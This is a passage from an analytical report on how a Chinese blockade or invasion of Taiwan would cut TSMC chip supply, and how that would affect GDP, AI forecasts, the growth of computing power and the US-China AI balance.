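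The multiplier of 1.25 is also uncertain. IEP took it from the middle of published estimates that range from 0.5 to 2. The ends of that range would give totals of about $1.1 trillion and $4.3 trillion, both below Bloomberg's $5.9 trillion. In a later article, IEP put the cost of a full-scale conflict at $10 trillion but gave no calculation, so that figure adds little support to Bloomberg's.

Other figures are smaller because they measure something narrower than GDP. Rhodium Group, a research firm, found that a blockade would put well over $2 trillion of economic activity at risk. Of this, $1.6 trillion is the yearly revenue of companies that use Taiwanese chips, which Rhodium estimated with a proportional rule like Bloomberg's. Revenue does not measure lost GDP because it includes the cost of parts bought from other companies. Rhodium also left out sanctions, military escalation and knock-on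 effects. IEP cites another estimate of $490 billion for a year without Taiwan's chips, which covers only electronics companies.

### What the figures leave out about AI

All of these estimates measure the loss in money, not in computing power. Bloomberg's model includes AI accelerators in the computer and electronics industry. A server that is never built reduces GDP by the value its makers would have added, just as a batch of phones of the same value would. That figure excludes the work the server would have done over the following years. A country could therefore lose a modest share of its GDP but most of its expected growth in computing power.

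The estimates may also understate the financial damage. Bloomberg's war scenario includes a financial shock about the size of the one in 2022, which came before most of the rise in the market value of TSMC's largest customers. In January 2024 the 20 largest were worth a combined total of around $7.4 trillion, according to The Day. By February 2026 the ten largest alone were worth $14 trillion, and big technology companies made up more than 30% of the S&P 500 index of US shares.

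A fall in share prices can reduce GDP indirectly, by leading households and companies to spend less. Spending on data centres would also drop if there were no accelerators to put in them, even if investors stayed calm. Bloomberg acknowledges that a market crash and a slump in AI investment could push the American loss above 6.6%, but does not estimate by how much.

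## How AI forecasts treat a disruption of Taiwan's chip supply

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Most timelines depend on how fast computing power grows, and therefore on TSMC, but few allow for a war that stops TSMC's production. Forecasters who consider such a war usually treat it as a consequence of the AI race, with China acting because it is falling behind. A few treat it as something that could happen for reasons unrelated to AI.

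### Forecasts that leave war out

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released a new timelines model around the start of 2026. Under the settings that Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, thought most likely, AI would automate coding in 2031 and become superintelligent (much better than the best human at every cognitive task) in 2034. The group also published overall forecasts meant to allow for factors outside the model, but it did not mention a war over Taiwan in them.

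The research group Epoch AI estimates in *AI chips* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Extending that trend into the 2030s assumes that Taiwan's fabs keep running. Epoch AI did model a Taiwan shock in October 2026, but its purpose was to compare how exposed the United States and China are to a chip shortage.

Leaving war out of a model is reasonable as long as readers know. Critics want forecasters to disclose the omission and estimate the chance of war separately. Their main argument is that an unrelated war had little time to happen first when many forecasters expected superintelligence around 2027, but could easily come first if superintelligence arrives in the 2030s. China wanted Taiwan long before the AI race, and some analysts think its armed forces aim to be ready for such a war by 2027, their centenary. The argument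 weakens if forecasts move earlier again, and even a median in the early 2030s leaves a substantial chance that superintelligence arrives sooner.

### War as a consequence of the AI race

The best-known scenario of this kind is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), which the AI Futures Project published before its newer model. In the scenario, China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026, and some Communist Party members discuss blockading or invading Taiwan to offset the West's advantage in chips. China's intelligence agencies instead concentrate on stealing the leading American company's AI model. By August 2027, China has 10% of the world's AI computing power and US companies have 70%. Hawks in Beijing again urge action against Taiwan, because TSMC still makes more than 80% of American AI chips.

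A similar pattern appeared in Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which teams represent the US and Chinese governments and large technology companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the recollections of three facilitators who ran 43 games between 2020 and 2024. In around a third of the most recent games, computing power was the leading factor in China's actions towards Taiwan, and the Chinese military seized TSMC's fabs. These seizures set American companies back significantly and sometimes helped China, if the Chinese team managed to restart production.

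War in a third of games does not imply a one-in-three chance of war in reality, because the players were mostly Americans and Europeans and the game rewards teams for winning a race. The facilitators also found that chip disruptions slowed AI progress without stopping it, but this finding partly reflects their own assumptions because they ruled on what happened in the games.

Ben Thompson's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* (2025), published in his technology newsletter Stratechery, argues that China had a strong reason to leave Taiwan alone as long as it needed TSMC's chips. US export controls weakened that reason by pushing China to make its own chips, while American AI companies came to depend completely on TSMC. Thompson adds that China also had a reason to wait, because its military and industrial position was improving every year. But if the United States were about to develop militarily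 important AI, and China could not get the chips to follow, waiting would become more dangerous than acting against Taiwan.

In Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* (2026), Thompson writes that China could destroy the fabs with missiles, without invading. He argues that if the United States alone had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage, China's best strategy would be to eliminate TSMC. He would therefore let Nvidia sell chips to China and let Chinese companies order from TSMC, while tightening the ban on chipmaking equipment. He accepts that this would free China to advance in AI.

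Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, also suggests that Beijing might try to slow American AI if it thought a breakthrough was near and its own progress was too slow. In all of these accounts, the risk of war rises as AI improves. A forecaster who accepts them cannot assume that today's odds of war will stay the same until advanced AI arrives.

### War as an outside event

The online scenario *An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline* has China invade in late 2026, a year or two earlier than planned. TSMC's engineers destroy their own plant to keep China from capturing it, and both countries lose their main source of new chips. China had not invaded by early December 2026, but the scenario shows how a war that China already intended to fight could delay AI.

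A 2023 paper put a number on the risk. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimated the chance that AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. They listed ten things that had to happen, estimated the probability of each on the condition that the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the results:

0.60 × 0.40 × 0.16 × 0.60 × 0.46 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.004, or 0.4%

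The first five numbers are the chances of inventing the algorithms, getting AI to learn faster than people, running it for less than $25 an hour, building good robots cheaply, and making enough chips and electricity. The other five are the chances of avoiding derailment by regulation, by delays that AI itself causes, by war, by pandemics and by economic depression. The eighth number puts the chance of avoiding derailment by war at 0.70, and the paper's main example of such a war is a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

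Without the war factor, the result is 0.57%, still below 1%, so the paper's conclusion depends little on Taiwan and much more on the other steps, especially the 16% chance that AI becomes cheap enough. But a factor of 0.70 cuts any probability by 30%, so it takes more percentage points off the estimates of forecasters who are more optimistic about the technology. Someone who put the chance at 50% without a war would have to lower it to 35%.

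AI has advanced quickly since 2023, and models now often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the paper's estimates for the technical steps look too low. For example, raising each of the first three numbers to 0.90 gives 7.6% with the war factor and 10.8% without it.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders base the 70% partly on China's military preparations and its stated aim of taking Taiwan, and partly on their expectation that AI progress itself will make war more likely, because countries that fall behind may lash out.

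One objection to the paper was that Samsung and Intel could replace TSMC. Samsung was perhaps one generation behind, Intel perhaps two, and Nvidia had recently used Samsung for some of its chips. This is a good objection to a forecast for 2043, since rivals would have many years to expand, but it is weaker over three or four years, because neither could take over TSMC's orders that quickly.

Prediction markets give higher odds of war than the paper might suggest. Around the start of 2026, traders on Manifold, a play-money market, put the chance of a Chinese invasion at about 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. Both figures imply an annual chance of 11% or 12%. At 11% a year, the chance that an invasion comes before advanced AI is 11% if that AI is one year away and 44% if it is five years away.

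Those odds are nearly a year old and may be too high, since players have little to lose by being wrong. They also probably exclude blockades, which could stop the fabs without a landing. The paper's 30% chance of derailment over 20 years is equivalent to less than 2% a year, but it covers only wars that would delay AI beyond 2043, so a war could delay AI by three years without counting as a derailment.

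### A supply shock traced through to computing power

Forecasters could study a real supply shock during the 2026 war with Iran. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) examined what would happen to AI if the Strait of Hormuz stayed closed for many more months. The closure had cut off about 20% of the world's liquefied natural gas and raised gas prices in Europe and Asia by about 70%. The study traced the shock through each part of the supply chain and rated the risk of disruption.

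Higher power prices posed little risk to the fabs in Asia. TSMC used about 8% of Taiwan's electricity in 2024, but its power bill was only about $3 billion, less than 3% of its revenue. With operating margins above 50%, it could easily pay double. Epoch AI estimated that power prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten production.

The same reasoning applied to helium, which fabs use to cool wafers. The Persian Gulf supplies about a third of the world's helium, but chipmakers could outbid most other buyers. Epoch AI saw more risk to data centres in the Gulf states, and the most risk to Gulf investment, because the war was cutting the oil and gas income that funds it. It concluded that even a long closure probably would not derail the growth in computing power.

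Events since then are consistent with that conclusion. In sales data through mid-2026, Epoch AI found growth still at about 2.5-fold a year. There was some evidence of a slowdown, but it was not statistically significant and may have been a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

The low rating for Asian fabs depends on TSMC being able to pay more for fuel, so it would not apply to a blockade of Taiwan, when there may be none to buy. How long the fabs kept running would then depend on the Taiwanese government's rationing, as it did in the CSIS wargames. The method is still useful for a blockade because it shows which inputs matter and where a shortage would affect AI.

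### How far behind AI would fall

The delay depends on the distinction between compute stock, the total computing power of installed AI chips, and compute flow, the computing power of new chips added in a given period. A war in Taiwan would cut the flow but leave the stock in place.

This example is an illustration, not a forecast, and sets the stock at 1 when the war begins. If sales grow steadily at 2.5-fold a year, the stock grows at the same rate and would normally reach 2.5 after a year. (The actual stock grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI in November 2026.) The 1.5 units of growth are new chips. If only a tenth of them arrive, the stock reaches 1.15, a level it would normally have reached in less than two months, so computing power is about ten months behind.

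| Years since supply fell | Stock with normal supply | Stock with a tenth of planned supply | Delay with a tenth | Delay with no new chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.15 | 10 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 6.25 | 1.53 | 18 months | 24 months |
| 3 | 15.6 | 2.46 | 24 months | 36 months |

The example assumes that installed chips do not wear out and that the surviving tenth of supply keeps growing 2.5-fold a year. That growth would be difficult for fabs outside Taiwan, so the delays could be longer.

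How chip production recovers after a war matters as much as how long the war lasts. Suppose a blockade stops all new chips for a year but leaves the fabs intact. If production then returned at once to the level previously planned for that date, computing power would be less than four months behind schedule a year later. If production restarted at its pre-blockade level and grew from there, AI would stay a full year behind. The second case is more realistic, because TSMC could hardly install new machines during a blockade.

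If the fabs were destroyed, the delay would depend on how long it took to replace them. Published guesses range from 20 months to 15 years. The 20-month figure is an estimate of how long other companies would need to catch up with TSMC. That may be long enough to narrow the technology gap, but it is too short to replace TSMC's output. C.C. Wei of TSMC said in January 2026 that a new fab takes two to three years to build. He expected the $52 billion to $56 billion that TSMC planned to invest that year to add almost nothing to supply in 2026 and only a little in 2027.

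The 15-year guess comes from a prediction in a 2022 online discussion that world microprocessor production would fall to the level of the early 2000s. That is hard to believe if only Taiwan's fabs are lost. Much of the world's chip capacity is elsewhere, and volume production has begun in Arizona since 2022. Production could fall that far only if the war also cut off fabs in other countries from machines and materials.

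Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*, reported that more than 5% of US chipmakers' equipment and materials come from China, which has about 90% of the rare earths needed to make chips. Three to seven years seems a plausible range for replacing most of TSMC's output. The low end is roughly the time needed to build and equip fabs for an existing process, and the high end is Wei's estimate for an entirely new process.

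AI would keep improving during a disruption, because better algorithms do not require new chips. *AI 2027* attributes about half of current AI progress to algorithms and half to computing power. If that is right and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, a year without new chips would delay AI progress by about six months. Three years with a tenth of planned supply would delay it by about a year.

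A disruption could slow AI progress even less if AI speeds up research. In *AI 2027*, AI eventually makes algorithms improve ten times as fast, while computing power grows at its normal rate. Overall progress is then about 5.5 times as fast as before, and it would still be 5 times as fast without any new chips.

That is probably too optimistic, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. In the same scenario, hundreds of thousands of copies of a later model, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person, speed up algorithmic progress only about 50-fold, because they are short of computing power for experiments. A country that lost its supply of new chips could still run experiments on its old ones, but only by taking capacity from training models or serving customers. The loss of progress would therefore probably be more than half the delay in computing power.

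### Whether the United States or China would lose more

The United States would lose more new computing power than China in a disruption, because it buys most of the accelerators that TSMC makes. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* (2026) warns that a conflict would threaten the future of the American AI industry. A commenter on the online post *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* suggested that China could roughly match the United States in computing power by cutting off Taiwan's supply.

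If Taiwan's chip supply were disrupted, China would be unlikely to overtake the United States in AI computing power for years, because the United States already has far more of it. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If American companies still received a tenth of Nvidia's planned output, they would add at least two and a half times as much computing power as Huawei would produce.

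Even if the United States received no new AI chips, China would need a long time to catch up. If the world's stock is 100 units, the United States has 72 and China has 10. Normal growth would add 150 units in a year. If Nvidia made all 150, Huawei would add fewer than 6 in the same year, and at that rate China would need more than ten years to close the 62-unit gap. Output from other Chinese chipmakers or faster growth at Huawei would shorten that time. But Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 without foreign memory chips, which a war could make harder to get.

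Despite export controls, China also depends on AI chips made in Taiwan. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total computing power. IFP, a US think tank, estimated that a new US export rule could let China buy up to a million chips, with about four times the computing power of the AI chips it could make itself that year. A war would probably end both the smuggling and the legal purchases.

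Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to supply shocks in chips of all kinds. The estimate covers the whole economy, so it does not show which country's AI companies would suffer more. The balance could also change if either side attacked the other's fabs or data centres, or if China captured TSMC's fabs and managed to run them.

These figures weaken Thompson's argument that a decisive American lead would give China reason to destroy TSMC. Once the lead was decisive, the United States would already have the chips that produced it, and destroying the fabs would not take them away. China would gain more by acting earlier, while American companies still needed many more chips, but it would then risk war over a lead that might never become decisive.
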